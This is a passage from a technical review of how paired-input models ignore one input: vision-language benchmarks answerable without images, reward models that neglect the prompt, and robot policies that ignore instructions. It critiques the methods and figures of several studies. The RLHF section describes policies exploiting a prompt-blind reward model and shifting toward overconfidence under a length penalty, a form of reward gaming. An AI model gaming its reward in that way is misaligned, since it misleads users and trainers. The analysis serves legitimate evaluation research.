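| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49.6 | 68.0 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| MMMU-Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | 44.6 | 81.0 | 0.55 | 0.35 |

After the correction, the text still accounts for a quarter to nearly two thirds of the above-chance accuracy, so the tests have a problem. But one of the paper's main claims, that blind accuracy exceeded the accuracy added by images for every model on every test, is inconsistent with the counts. For Gemini 3 Pro, images added 36.7 points on MicroVQA, more than its blind score of 32.1, and they also added more than its blind score on MedXpertQA-MM. The two sets of figures may come from separate runs.

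Neither ratio measures how often a model ignores an image it has been given. A model that can guess an answer without the image may still use the image when it has one, just as a doctor who could guess a diagnosis from the patient's history may still look at the scan. Asadi and colleagues say they don't claim that models never use images.

### Dropping every question that a model answers blind

Their proposed repair, B-Clean, has three main steps:

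1. Run every model in the comparison on the test without images.
2. Delete each question that at least one of them answers correctly.
3. Score all the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

An optional step also deletes questions that a trained text-only model can answer. The researchers skipped this step and applied the rest of the procedure to three models.

| Test | Questions kept | GPT-5.1, before and after | Gemini 2.5 Pro, before and after | Gemini 3 Pro, before and after |
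|---|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 240 of 1,042 | 61.5, 15.4 | 63.5, 22.1 | 68.8, 23.2 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 514 of 2,000 | 65.5, 41.1 | 65.9, 39.1 | 77.8, 52.3 |
| MMMU-Pro | 428 of 1,730 | 76.0, 67.1 | 68.0, 68.2 | 81.0, 72.8 |

Much of this deletion could be due to luck. Suppose that every question needs its image and that three models guess independently among five options. The chance that all three get a question wrong is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, so B-Clean would delete about 49% of the questions. The loss grows with each model added to the comparison.

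| Models guessing at random | Deleted, five options | Deleted, four options | Deleted, yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 49% | 58% | 88% |
| 5 | 67% | 76% | 97% |
| 10 | 89% | 94% | 99.9% |

The real models did better than random guessers, but they mostly answered different questions correctly. If all three had succeeded on largely the same questions, B-Clean would have deleted little more than the share the best model answered correctly blind, which was 45% to 50%. If their successes had been unrelated, it would have deleted 79% of MicroVQA, 82% of MedXpertQA-MM and 85% of MMMU-Pro. It actually deleted 77%, 74% and 75%, much closer to the second case. Some models may know things that others don't, but lucky guesses would produce the same pattern.

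The remaining questions aren't a fair sample either. Every model answered them wrongly without the image, so a model that falls back on that same answer when it can't make out the image will fail. Mislabelled questions are also more likely to remain. The MicroVQA scores of 15% to 23%, though near chance for five options, therefore don't show that the models can't read microscope images. SNLI's hard subset has the same weakness.

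Asadi and colleagues report that the ranking changed on two of the three tests, and they take this as a sign that correct answers given without the image had inflated the original ranking. Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three. The other two models swapped places on MMMU-Pro, where about five questions separated them after cleaning, and on MedXpertQA-MM, where about ten did. Deleting questions at random could easily reorder models this close together, and the study doesn't compare its cleaning with random deletion. The researchers do warn that the cleaned scores depend on which models took part and can't be compared with other models' scores.

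### Filtering before publication

Before publishing a test, some builders remove questions that can be answered without the image. MMMU-Pro is a version of MMMU without the questions that text-only models could solve, yet the three models above still answered 45% to 50% of it correctly without the images. Filtering removes only the questions that the models used for it can answer, and later models can answer more.

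MMStar's builders also removed questions that language models could answer without the image. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) checked this filtering by adding a text-only run for each model to existing results. It found that text-only answers sometimes matched the full run's accuracy, but that chance would produce most of these ties. Even text-only answers unrelated to the questions would tie 17.0% of the time.

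Repeating the blind run helps separate lucky guesses from answers based on cues in the text. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive visual reasoning, gave GPT-6 Astra 522 tasks three times without the images or videos. The model passed 67 tasks at least once but only four on all three attempts. A rule that deletes a task after one blind success would have removed the 67 tasks, nearly all of them unnecessarily.

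### Tests that models fail without the image

GPT-6 Astra's overall score on that test was 6.6% blind and 53.6% with the images and videos. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) found similarly low blind scores with smaller models. They took 540 images from 21 public tests and kept the original questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro then wrote four new questions for each image, each using less of the original text than the one before, with the last based on the image alone. Six open-weight models answered 40% to 69% of the original questions correctly with the image and 5% to 9% without it. Across all the questions, the blind scores were about 1% to 9%.

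This result is hard to compare with the *Mirage* result, though it looks like the opposite. A blind score of 5% is far below chance on a multiple-choice test, so these models must often have had no answer options or have declined to answer. Either would lower the blind score even if the text contained useful cues. Also, a language model graded the answers, and the researchers ran only the smaller open-weight models blind.

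The new questions were much harder than the originals even with the image. Phi-4 Multimodal scored 49.8% on the original questions but 10.0% on those written from the image alone, for which human reviewers had to correct 42.8% of Gemini's answers. Lower scores don't prove that a question needs more vision, so the blind run is better evidence.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) falls between these results. Its 28 models averaged 35.5% on 1,116 scientific questions with images and 21.0% without them. Only 9.2% of the runs without images produced a response noting that the image was missing, so refusals can explain only part of the drop.

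### Damaging the image instead of removing it

A low blind score shows that a model needs some image, but not that it needs the details the question asks about. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Walter and colleagues (2026) covered part of each image in black or mixed it with noise. The table gives the range for seven open-weight models on three tests. POPE has questions about whether an object is in a photograph, A-OKVQA has multiple-choice questions that also require general knowledge, and MME tests various visual abilities.

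| Test | Original image | No image | 75% covered in black | 75% noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 94–98 | 50–57 | 76–81 | 54–75 |
| A-OKVQA | 77–90 | 38–51 | 64–72 | 64–73 |
| MME | 79–92 | 50–56 | 66–81 | 71–81 |

Lan and colleagues' conclusion that accuracy hardly responds to severe image damage is too strong for POPE. Guessing scores 50% on that test, so when Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 96% to 81% with most of the image covered, it lost a third of its above-chance accuracy. Noise cut its score to 60%. A model may also be able to recognize a kitchen from a quarter of a photograph and expect a sink. Without images, scores on A-OKVQA are well above the 25% expected from guessing among four options, although Lan and colleagues describe all the scores without images as near chance.

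In their most useful experiment, a counterfactual edit, they used an image generator to replace the object that a POPE question asked about, which changed the correct answer from "yes" to "no". Six models still answered "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. Some of those answers may have been right, if the generator left part of the object or another example of it in the picture, but the models clearly relied on the rest of the scene as well as on the object.

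In *The Visual Insensitivity Gap*, Zhang (2026) blurred only the part of the image that a question asked about and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much a model's next-word probabilities changed. This divergence is the average of log(p/q) over the possible words, weighted by p, where p is a word's probability with the clear image and q is its probability with the blurred one. Zhang calls an item insensitive if the divergence is below 0.05. With two possible answers, a fall from 95% to 85% in the favored answer's probability gives a divergence of about 0.05. Across six models and three tests, 40% to 97% of items were insensitive.

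In a check of 200 items with Qwen3-VL-8B, 41.5% were insensitive to blurring the region but only 6.0% to blurring the whole image, so insensitivity to blurring the region doesn't show that a model ignored the image. The model may have used the surroundings, the blurred object may still have been recognizable, or the software that located the region may have picked the wrong one.

Zhang argues that the visual information reaches the model but gets lost on the way to the answer. On 83 insensitive items, a simple classifier could tell blurred from clear images with 72% to 79% accuracy from the output of the models' image encoders, while the models' top answer changed in only 2% to 11% of cases. This result is consistent with Zhang's argument but doesn't establish it, because detecting a blur is easier than using the detail it hides, and because the 83 items were chosen because one model's probabilities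 had barely moved on them.

### Teaching models to decline

In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) tried to train models not to describe images that failed to upload. They first tested ten kinds of visual questions, from X-rays to documents, without the images. For 46.1% of the questions, at least one of five commercial models answered correctly. On questions with five options, at least one of five random guessers would be right 67% of the time, so the 46.1% can't be interpreted without knowing the format of each question. The gain from adding the image, which ranged from 1.2 to 77.3 points across the ten kinds, is more informative.

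They explain mirages with the second term of the chain rule, I(answer; image | question). A model that ignores the image can come within this amount of the lowest possible training loss, and the amount is very small when the question nearly determines the answer. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so the model isn't trained to handle them.

The method has two stages. The first adjusts the layer that passes image features to the language model, so that each question matches its own image better than wrong ones. The second trains the language model on four versions of every question. The model should answer when given the correct image and decline when given a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind or a wrong image of another kind.

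The researchers did 15 training runs across ten models. Before training, the models answered as if the image supported the question for 45.0% to 88.2% of the blank and wrong images. After training, they did so for 2.9% to 18.1%. On MMStar, which wasn't used in training, the rate fell from 38.0% to 5.2% with no loss of accuracy. A language model judged the responses, and a comparison with human labels showed that it overcounted mirages.

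The models also declined more questions about valid images. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the share declined rose from 2.6% to an average of 14.8% over four runs. In one run with InternVL3-8B, it reached 44.3%, and accuracy fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

The next table shows the results of training Qwen2.5-VL-7B on different subsets of the second stage's examples, without the first stage. The middle columns give the percentage of mirages.

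| Training examples | Blank image | Wrong image, same kind | Wrong image, other kind | Valid images declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.4 | 37.2 | 24.6 | 1.6 |
| Valid images only | 100.0 | 93.6 | 95.6 | 0.0 |
| Valid and blank images | 0.0 | 91.6 | 91.6 | 0.0 |
| All four versions | 0.0 | 17.0 | 1.4 | 22.2 |
| Valid images, with some unanswerable questions | 91.2 | 72.0 | 68.8 | 0.4 |

Ordinary training on valid images made mirages far more common. Adding blank images taught the model to recognize only blank images, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that used nothing else. The second stage produced most of the improvement. The first stage alone raised the mirage rate of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 45.0% to 72.6%.

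### A protocol for checking a test

The following procedure uses the parts of these studies that worked and guards against their main errors.

1. Run each model with and without the image, and change nothing else. Then repeat the blind run with a prompt that says the image is missing and asks for a best guess. Report both scores, and treat the higher one as a lower bound on what the text gives away. If the test uses templates or has a training split, also train a text-only model on similar questions.

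2. Rotate the answer options. Kołos, Statkiewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Jako Tako or Fluent?*, a Polish vision-language test, count a multiple-choice answer as correct only if the model picks it in every rotation. A model that always chooses the first option then gets no credit. Rotation can't rule out a lucky preference for one option's wording, so use several models.

3. Correct for chance. Average 1/(number of options) over the questions, and report the corrected ratio beside both raw scores. For free-form questions, use the score from always giving the most common answer to that type of question. Add confidence intervals, because the ratio is unstable when the score with images is close to chance.

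4. Count refusals separately. Suppose a model declines 60 of 100 five-option questions and gets 20 of the other 40 right. If refusals count as wrong, it scores 20%, the same as chance, which hides its 50% accuracy on the questions it answered. Giving each refusal the 0.2 points expected from a guess makes the score 32%. Don't rely on an "unknown" option to reveal doubt. When Lan and colleagues offered one and removed the image, six of their seven models never chose it.

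5. Edit the images. For a few hundred questions, make a counterfactual edit to the image, have people confirm the new answer, and score each original and its edit as a pair. Add edits of similar size that leave the answer unchanged, to see whether the model is reacting to traces of the editing. If the model should decline unsuitable images, test it on blank images and on wrong images of both kinds.

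6. Flag a question only if several models answer it blind in every rotation, and compare the number of flagged questions with the number expected from luck. Three random guessers would all be right on 0.8% of five-option questions. Rewrite flagged questions where possible. Kołos and colleagues replaced weak wrong options, added new ones or removed the options altogether. If deletion is necessary, compare it with random deletion, and choose the questions with models that won't appear in the ranking.

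7. Publish the answers to every question from both kinds of run, the exact prompts and the model versions. State what any mirage rate is a percentage of. In *Detect Before You Leap* (2026), it is a percentage of all inputs, a quarter of which have a suitable image, so a system that answers everything scores 75%. Ahmed and colleagues count only the unsuitable inputs, and the same behavior could score 100%.

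## Making a reward model read the prompt

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, the reward, which should be higher the better the response serves the prompt. Developers use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to write responses that get high rewards. The prompt and response form a paired input, and a reward model can make too little use of the prompt, much as an inference model can make too little use of the premise.

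Each training example has a prompt x, a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l. The usual method, the Bradley-Terry model, turns the two rewards into a probability that y_w is better:

P(y_w beats y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l))

The difference in parentheses is the reward gap. The loss is −log σ(gap), which falls from 0.69 at a gap of 0 to 0.05 at a gap of 3, so training widens the gap in favor of the preferred response.

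### Why the loss can fall without the prompt

A reward can have one part that depends only on the prompt, one that depends only on the response, and one that depends on both. The prompt-only part cancels in the gap between the two responses' rewards because both responses have the same prompt. Training can widen the gap through either of the other two parts, with the same effect on the loss.

Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF*, point out that there are far more possible responses than training examples, so a given pair of responses usually appears with only one prompt. If the same two responses also appeared under a second prompt with the opposite preference, a model that ignored prompts would produce the same reward gap both times, and its average loss on the two examples could not fall below 0.69. Ordinary preference data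 has almost no such examples, so a model can ignore prompts and still reach a lower loss.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) note in *RRM* that if 80% of the preferred responses are longer than the rejected ones, a model can reach 80% accuracy by counting words. This would lower the average loss to 0.50. In their training data, about 60% of the preferred responses were longer. Formatting and stock openings can also be cues.

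### Replacing the prompt

To audit a trained reward model, Mao and colleagues keep both responses, replace the prompt with others from the dataset and recompute the gap between the two rewards. They tried this on QRM-Llama3-8B, a public model with strong benchmark results, using two of the datasets it was trained on. With random prompts, the gaps stayed centered near their original values.

A random prompt usually makes both responses irrelevant, so a model that scored only how well they answered it would give them similar rewards. The result therefore suggests that most of the gap between their rewards came from the responses alone. But the model was trained only on responses written for their prompts, so it might use the prompt when at least one response addresses it and score general quality when neither does. A stricter audit uses a new prompt that both responses address but that makes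 the originally rejected one the better answer.

### Splitting the reward gap

Mao and colleagues divide each gap into a prompt-free part, which is the same for every prompt, and a prompt-related part, which is the rest. The prompt-free part is the constant c for which

average over prompts of σ(gap − c) = 1/2

Once c is subtracted, the model has no overall preference between the two responses. Suppose three equally weighted prompts give gaps of 3, 1 and −1. Then c is 1:

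| Prompt | Gap | Prompt-related gap (gap − 1) | σ(gap − 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Second | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Third | −1 | −2 | 0.12 |
| Average | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |

The average of σ(gap − c) always falls as c rises, so bisection can find c without a second reward model.

In this example, c equals the average gap only because the gaps are symmetric. In an example from the paper, the first response scores a million points higher than the second under one prompt in a thousand, and one point lower under all the others. The average gap is about 999 in favor of the first response, but c is about −1, which reflects the usual preference for the second.

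Mao and colleagues use information theory to choose how to split the reward into a prompt-related part and a prompt-free part. The preference implied by the prompt-related part must have no mutual information with the model's average preference across prompts, and the prompt-free part must reflect only that average preference. Among the splits that meet both conditions, they choose one that makes the prompt-related preference as uncertain as possible over the whole dataset. Without this last requirement, one part could be infinitely large and the other infinitely negative.

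The result depends heavily on how much weight each prompt gets. In principle, a prompt's weight is its probability given the two responses, which researchers can calculate if they have the language model that wrote the responses. For other datasets, Mao and colleagues give the original prompt a fixed weight p and divide the rest equally among the random prompts. If the original prompt in the table had a weight of 0.8 and the other two had 0.1 each, c would be about 2.6, so most of the original gap of 3 would count as prompt-free even though the reward model hadn't changed. With p = 1, the whole gap counts as prompt-free. Mao and colleagues defend this as a pessimistic estimate, since there is no evidence from other prompts that the preference depends on the prompt. The split is therefore more useful for ranking examples under one fixed weighting than for stating what share of a model's judgment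 doesn't depend on the prompt.

### Training first on pairs with a small prompt-free gap

Mao and colleagues use the split to choose training examples:

1. Draw an example and compute c, counting a preference for y_w as positive.
2. If c is below a threshold, train on the example.
3. If it is above the threshold, put the example back for later, up to a limited number of times.
4. After each update, sort the recent values of c into a low and a high cluster, and move the threshold toward the boundary between them.

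When c is strongly negative, the model tends to favor the rejected response whatever the prompt, so training on the example corrects that tendency. When c is large and positive, the model already favors the preferred response whatever the prompt, and more training on the example could strengthen the habit. In a dataset where longer responses usually win, the method prioritizes pairs where the shorter response wins, as training against a bias model does.

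The researchers first tested the new method by training a model with one billion parameters on two datasets they had altered. They scored it on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher reward. In one dataset, the preferred response was longer in 80% of pairs. After training on that dataset, accuracy on RewardBench was 50.6% with ordinary training and 55.8% with the new method.

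For the other dataset, they copied examples and added an instruction to the end of each copied prompt that reversed the preference, such as "Give a response that is as short as possible". These copies resemble counterfactually augmented data, but ordinary training on the mixture gave 46.4% accuracy, compared with 52.0% for training on unaltered examples. The new instructions made the preference depend on length, and the model learned to favor the originally rejected responses. The new method brought accuracy back to 51.6%. Adding edited prompts can evidently reduce accuracy when the preference depends on the same feature in all of them.

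On 300,000 ordinary comparisons, the method raised accuracy from 72% to 82% for a model built on Llama-3-8B and from 66% to 75% for one built on Mistral-7B. These gains are much larger than the variation between training runs. They show that the models generalize better, but they don't measure how much more the models' reward gaps depend on the prompt. RewardBench pairs each set of responses with only one prompt, so a model could get many items right from the responses alone.

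### Borrowing responses from other examples

Liu and colleagues change the data instead. They start from a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. The prompt and the two responses determine a contextual signal, which is how much better one response serves the prompt. The responses alone determine an artifact, such as a difference in length. Only the signal should influence the preference label. If the signal and the artifact always favor the same response, the training data can't show which of them the label depends on.

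To separate them, Liu and colleagues give each prompt the responses from two other randomly chosen examples. With its own two responses, the prompt now has six, which form 15 pairs. One is the original comparison, and the other 14 get labels by rule:

| Responses in the pair | Number of new pairs | Label |
|---|---|---|
| One from this prompt, one borrowed | 8 | The prompt's own response wins |
| Both borrowed | 6 | Tie |

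Even a rejected response ranks above one taken from another example, because a person or model wrote it for this prompt. Two of the six ties pair another example's preferred response with its rejected one, so they train the model to remove the score gap that persisted in the audit of QRM-Llama3-8B.

The new pairs make a response's identity much less informative about whether it wins. A preferred response starts with one win and no losses. In the full augmented set, it also beats four borrowed responses and loses four times when other prompts borrow it, for a total of five wins and four losses. A rejected response ends up with four wins and five losses. In practice, Liu and colleagues took a random half of the new pairs and discarded those that an ordinary reward model already judged nearly correctly, which left 2.4 million examples, including the 700,000 originals.

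They trained a model based on Gemma-2-9b-it that reads both responses together and picks one. Its RewardBench results were:

| Category | Ordinary training | With borrowed responses |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 97.8 | 96.5 |
| Chat Hard | 51.5 | 65.6 |
| Safety | 78.5 | 83.9 |
| Reasoning | 94.6 | 90.6 |
| Average | 80.6 | 84.2 |

They also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 responses to each prompt. The ordinary model's choices averaged 2,992 characters, and the new model's averaged 1,770. After adjusting for length, the new model's choices beat GPT-4's responses 62.8% of the time, compared with 40.5% for the ordinary model's. In another test, the researchers added "Sure, here is the response:" to a tenth of the preferred training responses. The new model was less likely than the ordinary one to choose responses with that opening.

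Training on the new pairs can leave a shortcut that uses both the prompt and the response, so Liu and colleagues' proposition that this training removes the artifact's influence on the label is too strong. A model could check whether each response is on topic and choose the longer one when both are. It would get every new label right and still decide the original comparisons by length. The shorter responses suggest that this wasn't the main outcome, but the new pairs mostly teach a model to judge relevance, and teach it little about which of two relevant responses is better. The ties contributed little. A language model trained with a reward model that hadn't seen them had an adjusted win rate of 51.7% instead of 52.5%, and it scored slightly higher on a second test.

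Mao and colleagues object that training on mismatched pairs interferes with the real preferences. In their comparison, the Llama model trained this way scored 77% on RewardBench and the Mistral model scored 70%, about halfway between ordinary training and their own method. They ran both methods themselves, so an independent comparison would be more convincing.

### Recovering the prompt from the response

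Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, reward a response for revealing what the prompt asked. They train a decoder that sees only the response and predicts the numbers with which a language model represents the prompt. If s is the decoder's error, the new loss is

−log σ(gap + k · (s_w − s_l))

When the preferred response has the lower error, the added term is negative, so the reward model must widen its own gap further to reach the same loss. When the preferred response has the higher error, the example has less effect. The constant k sets the strength of the added term. On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 86.8%.

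The decoder had a lower error for the preferred response than for a stylistic rewrite of it in 87.7% of cases, so it detects some changes that serve no purpose. But it did little better than chance at telling preferred responses from rejected ones. Lu and colleagues take the near-chance result as a sign that the decoder adds information that the preference labels lack. They also argue that the method works because preferred responses usually match the prompt better, but the same result gives that argument little support. A response that merely restated the question might also get a low error.

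*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) splits the reward model's internal representation into one part that determines the reward and another for attributes such as length and flattery. It uses gradient reversal to keep information about the reward out of the second part. As with hypothesis-only classifiers, checking that the information is gone would require training a new classifier.

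### Prompts that change which response is best

In *RMGAP*, Zhou and Li (2026) built a test that a reward model can't pass by judging responses alone. Each of its 1,097 items has four responses to the same request, which differ in features such as formality, length and technical detail. For each response, a language model wrote a prompt that makes that response the best of the four. In an item about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a terse, formal response. Another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop, which suits a long, casual one.

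A model that ignores the prompt scores 50% on pairs, as with a contrast set, and 25% when it has to pick the best of four.

Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The best scores were 70.0% on pairs and 49.3% on choosing among four. A model that ignored the prompt would score 50% on pairs, so the strongest models use the prompt but are only two fifths of the way from that baseline to perfect accuracy. By the bounds for scoring contrast sets, a model that gets 70% of these comparisons right picks the correct response under both prompts for between 40% and 70% of response pairs.

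Each prompt also has two paraphrases. The model with the best pair score ranked the four responses in the same order under all three wordings in 58% of cases. A model that ignored the prompt would do so every time, so consistency is a good sign only if the model is also accurate.

RMGAP mostly tests whether a reward model follows requests about style, so a model could do badly on it and still detect when a response answers the wrong question. Language models wrote both the prompts and the responses, and the prompt writer saw the responses first, so a reward model may get some answers right just by matching vocabulary.

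### Qualities that deserve reward under any prompt

Some preferences should stay the same when the prompt changes. Invented medical facts or garbled sentences make a response worse under nearly any prompt. Mao and colleagues call a large prompt-free gap a prejudice, and the causal graph of Liu and colleagues treats everything that depends only on the responses as an artifact. These definitions can fail to distinguish a preference for accuracy from a preference for length.

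Tie labels may have caused the four-point drop in Reasoning in Liu and colleagues' results. A wrong step in a calculation is often visible without the question, but a tie label trains the model to disregard it when the prompt changes. Liu and colleagues suggest instead that artifacts matter less in mathematics and coding, which explains why there was little to gain but not why accuracy fell. The drop isn't inevitable, since borrowed responses raised the Llama model's Reasoning score from 78% to 82% in Mao and colleagues' main comparison.

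Refusals cause the opposite problem. A safe refusal may say little about the request, so Lu and colleagues' decoder can rate it less relevant than a harmful answer. They therefore switch off the added term when the preferred response's error exceeds the rejected response's by more than a set amount.

A reasonable aim is a reward model that generally favors accuracy and clarity but whose other preferences the prompt can override. Testing this requires two kinds of response pairs. In the first kind, one response contains a serious error, and the model should prefer the other response under every prompt that asks for a truthful answer. In the second kind, the responses are equally sound but suit different requests, and the model's preference should reverse with the prompt. A repair that shrinks every score gap that appears without the prompt would do badly on the first kind.

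### Training a language model against a prompt-blind reward

In RLHF, the language model being trained is called the policy. Training usually penalizes it for moving too far from a reference model, its starting point. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the policy that best balances the two:

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β)

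Here π_ref is the reference model, and a smaller β means a weaker penalty. If the reward depends only on y, the exponential factor for a given response is the same under every prompt. The policy still depends on the prompt because the reference model does, but training pushes it toward the same high-reward responses for every prompt.

Suppose the reference model gives a direct answer 90% of the time and a long, generic one 10% of the time, and the reward model scores the generic one two points higher. The generic answer's share rises to 45% with β = 1 and to 86% with β = 0.5. Choosing the best of several responses is less dangerous, because the reference model generates all the candidates in response to this prompt.

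Penalizing one known cue may only lead the model to exploit another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with a penalty on length. Average responses shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or pieces of words), but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. The same training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels. The researchers conclude that the training pressure had shifted from length to confidence, though shorter responses could also have lowered accuracy by leaving less room to work out an answer.

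They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of responses, such as RewardBench, can always distinguish a successful repair from one that shifts the bias or overcorrects. They surveyed 30 published studies of repairs, and none reported enough evidence to tell these outcomes apart. They recommend using the repaired reward model to select responses from, or to train, at least two different reference models, then measuring the correctness, length, confidence and flattery of the resulting responses. A team worried that its reward model neglects the prompt should also repeat the prompt replacement on those responses, because a reward model that uses the prompt on its training data may not do so on text optimized to score well on it.

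## Making a robot policy follow its instruction

A robot policy is a model that chooses a robot's movements. A vision-language-action model is a policy that receives camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the stove", and outputs the next short series of arm and gripper movements. Developers usually build one by training a pretrained vision-language model to imitate recorded demonstrations.

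A robot policy receives images and an instruction as a paired input. People who record demonstrations often repeat one task in the same scene, so a view of a cabinet may appear in the data only with "open the cabinet". A policy can then imitate every demonstration without using the instruction, but it will do the wrong thing when someone requests another task in that scene.

### How much an instruction can add

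Xu and colleagues, who traced this neglect to the training data in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, also derived a limit on what a policy can gain from the instruction. Call the movement a, the instruction ℓ and the image v. As in the chain rule for information, what the instruction adds about the movement has two equivalent forms:

I(a; ℓ | v) = H(a | v) − H(a | v, ℓ) = H(ℓ | v) − H(ℓ | v, a)

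The last term is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once one knows both the image and the movement. It can't be negative, so

I(a; ℓ | v) ≤ H(ℓ | v)

If a scene has only one possible task, H(ℓ | v) is log₂ 1, or 0 bits, and the instruction adds no information about which movement to make. With four equally likely tasks, H(ℓ | v) is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The instruction then adds the full 2 bits if each task requires a different movement at that moment, but only 1 bit if two tasks begin with a reach to the left and two with a reach to the right.

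Like a vision-language model that ignores the image, a policy that ignores the instruction can come within this bound, H(ℓ | v), of the lowest possible training loss. The bound can be small even when a scene has several tasks, because the arm's position soon shows which task it is doing. If the instruction provides 2 bits of information in each of the first 5 frames of 100 and none afterward, the average is 0.1 bits per frame. But a robot that starts toward the wrong object will probably fail the whole task.

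The bound shows that a policy that ignores language would have nearly the lowest possible loss, but it doesn't prove Xu and colleagues' conclusion that training produces such a policy. The bound depends on whether similar scenes appear with different instructions. Xu and colleagues also stress that each demonstration has many frames but one instruction, but that imbalance doesn't determine the bound.

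### Policies trained without instructions

*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained partial-input baselines that never received an instruction. The table compares the baselines' success rates with those of the same model trained with instructions. All tests ran in simulation.

| Test | With instructions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| RoboCasa (24 tabletop tasks) | 47.8 | 44.6 |
| LIBERO Spatial | 97.8 | 90.2 |
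| LIBERO Object | 98.8 | 99.6 |
| LIBERO Long | 92.0 | 86.0 |
| LIBERO Goal | 97.4 | 9.8 |
| SimplerEnv | 55.2 | near 0 |

In three of the LIBERO suites, each scene has one task. LIBERO Goal has ten tasks in one scene, so the instruction gives up to 3.3 bits of information about the task at the start. A score of 9.8% is about what a policy would get there by picking a task at random.

With 1,200 trials per policy, the gap of 3.2 points on RoboCasa could be due to chance. But on the four tasks that involve moving an object off a plate, the policy with instructions succeeded in 58.5% of trials and the one without in 42.0%, so instructions seem to help with some tasks.

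The policies tested in SimplerEnv were trained on recordings of real robots. The training loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. Lian and colleagues call these losses comparable, although the first is more than 60% higher. They treat the failure in simulation of the policy trained without instructions as the key evidence for a visual shortcut. But without an instruction, a policy may be unable to tell what to do in an unfamiliar scene, so its failure is weak evidence about policies that do receive instructions.

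Their remedy changes the training objective. It rewards a movement for making the instruction easier to infer than it is from the image alone:

log p(ℓ | v, a) − log p(ℓ | v) = log π(a | v, ℓ) − log p(a | v)

Here π is the full policy and p(a | v) is an image-only policy. By Bayes' rule, the two sides are equal. During training, the model processes each example twice, with 64 learned tokens placed before the instruction in one pass and after it in the other. These tokens pass information to the part of the model that generates movements. Because the model processes its input from left to right, the tokens carry only visual information when they come before the instruction, and can carry both visual and instruction information when they come after it. The robot uses only the second arrangement, so it needs no extra computation after training.

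The implementation doesn't quite match the formula. It estimates p(ℓ | v, a) from the tokens that come before the instruction. Those tokens depend only on the image, so they contain no information about the instruction beyond what is in the image, and the derivation therefore doesn't explain the gains.

In simulation, LangForce raised the success rate from 55.2% to 66.5% on SimplerEnv and from 47.8% to 52.6% on RoboCasa, though one passage in the paper gives 63.5% for SimplerEnv. Adding the tokens without the new objective gave 57.5% on SimplerEnv. On a real Franka arm, LangForce moved the requested vegetable in 97 of 120 trials, compared with 71 for the same model with ordinary training. When the block was a color absent from the robot's demonstrations, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials, compared with 2 for ordinary training and 7 for π0.5, a policy from the company Physical Intelligence.

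### Keeping the scene and changing the instruction

Researchers can test whether a policy follows its instruction by making a counterfactual edit to that instruction. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) did this for 50 tasks in a simulated benchmark called LIBERO-CF. They kept LIBERO's scene layouts but told the robot to do other feasible tasks, such as picking up an object that had only been in the background during training. Some tasks involved objects absent from the LIBERO training data. For each trial, they recorded whether the robot did the new task or the scene's original one.

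| Policy | Ordinary LIBERO | LIBERO, no instruction | LIBERO-CF: new task | LIBERO-CF: original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 69.1 | 0.4 | 78.6 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 18.5 | 9.6 | 45.0 |
| π0.5 | 96.9 | 51.7 | 13.2 | 60.9 |

π0 illustrates why deleting a part can mislead. It succeeded in only 18.5% of ordinary trials without an instruction, which might suggest that it depends on language. But when the instruction requested something else, it still completed the original task in 45.0% of trials.

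Some of the failures on new tasks had other causes. In one suite, Fang and colleagues removed the object that the original task used. The average success rate of the three policies rose from 20% to 40%, so the familiar object had caused some of the failures. The policies still failed most trials, perhaps because they couldn't perform the new movements reliably.

*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) supports the link to the training data. It reports that OpenVLA-OFT followed swapped instructions in LIBERO Goal, where only the instruction identifies the task, but ignored them where the layout predicted the task. A policy may still process an instruction that it doesn't follow. *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) found, in simulation and on real robots, that changing the instruction altered a policy's intermediate predictions, although its attention could stay on the original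 object.

In *LA4VLA*, Lin, Du and colleagues (2026) instead kept the instruction and changed the image. They trained a policy on short motions such as "move upward" and tested it on 100 cases. It moved in the instructed direction 98% of the time with the usual image, 63% with no image, and 35% with an image from the opposite motion. Since 35% is below the 50% expected by chance, the conflicting image often reversed the movement.

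A policy can also respond to an instruction without looking for the object it names. Instead, the policy uses the words to retrieve the object's location from training, which *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) calls an instruction shortcut. A test can detect this only if it moves the object as well as changing the instruction.

### Subtracting the image-only movement

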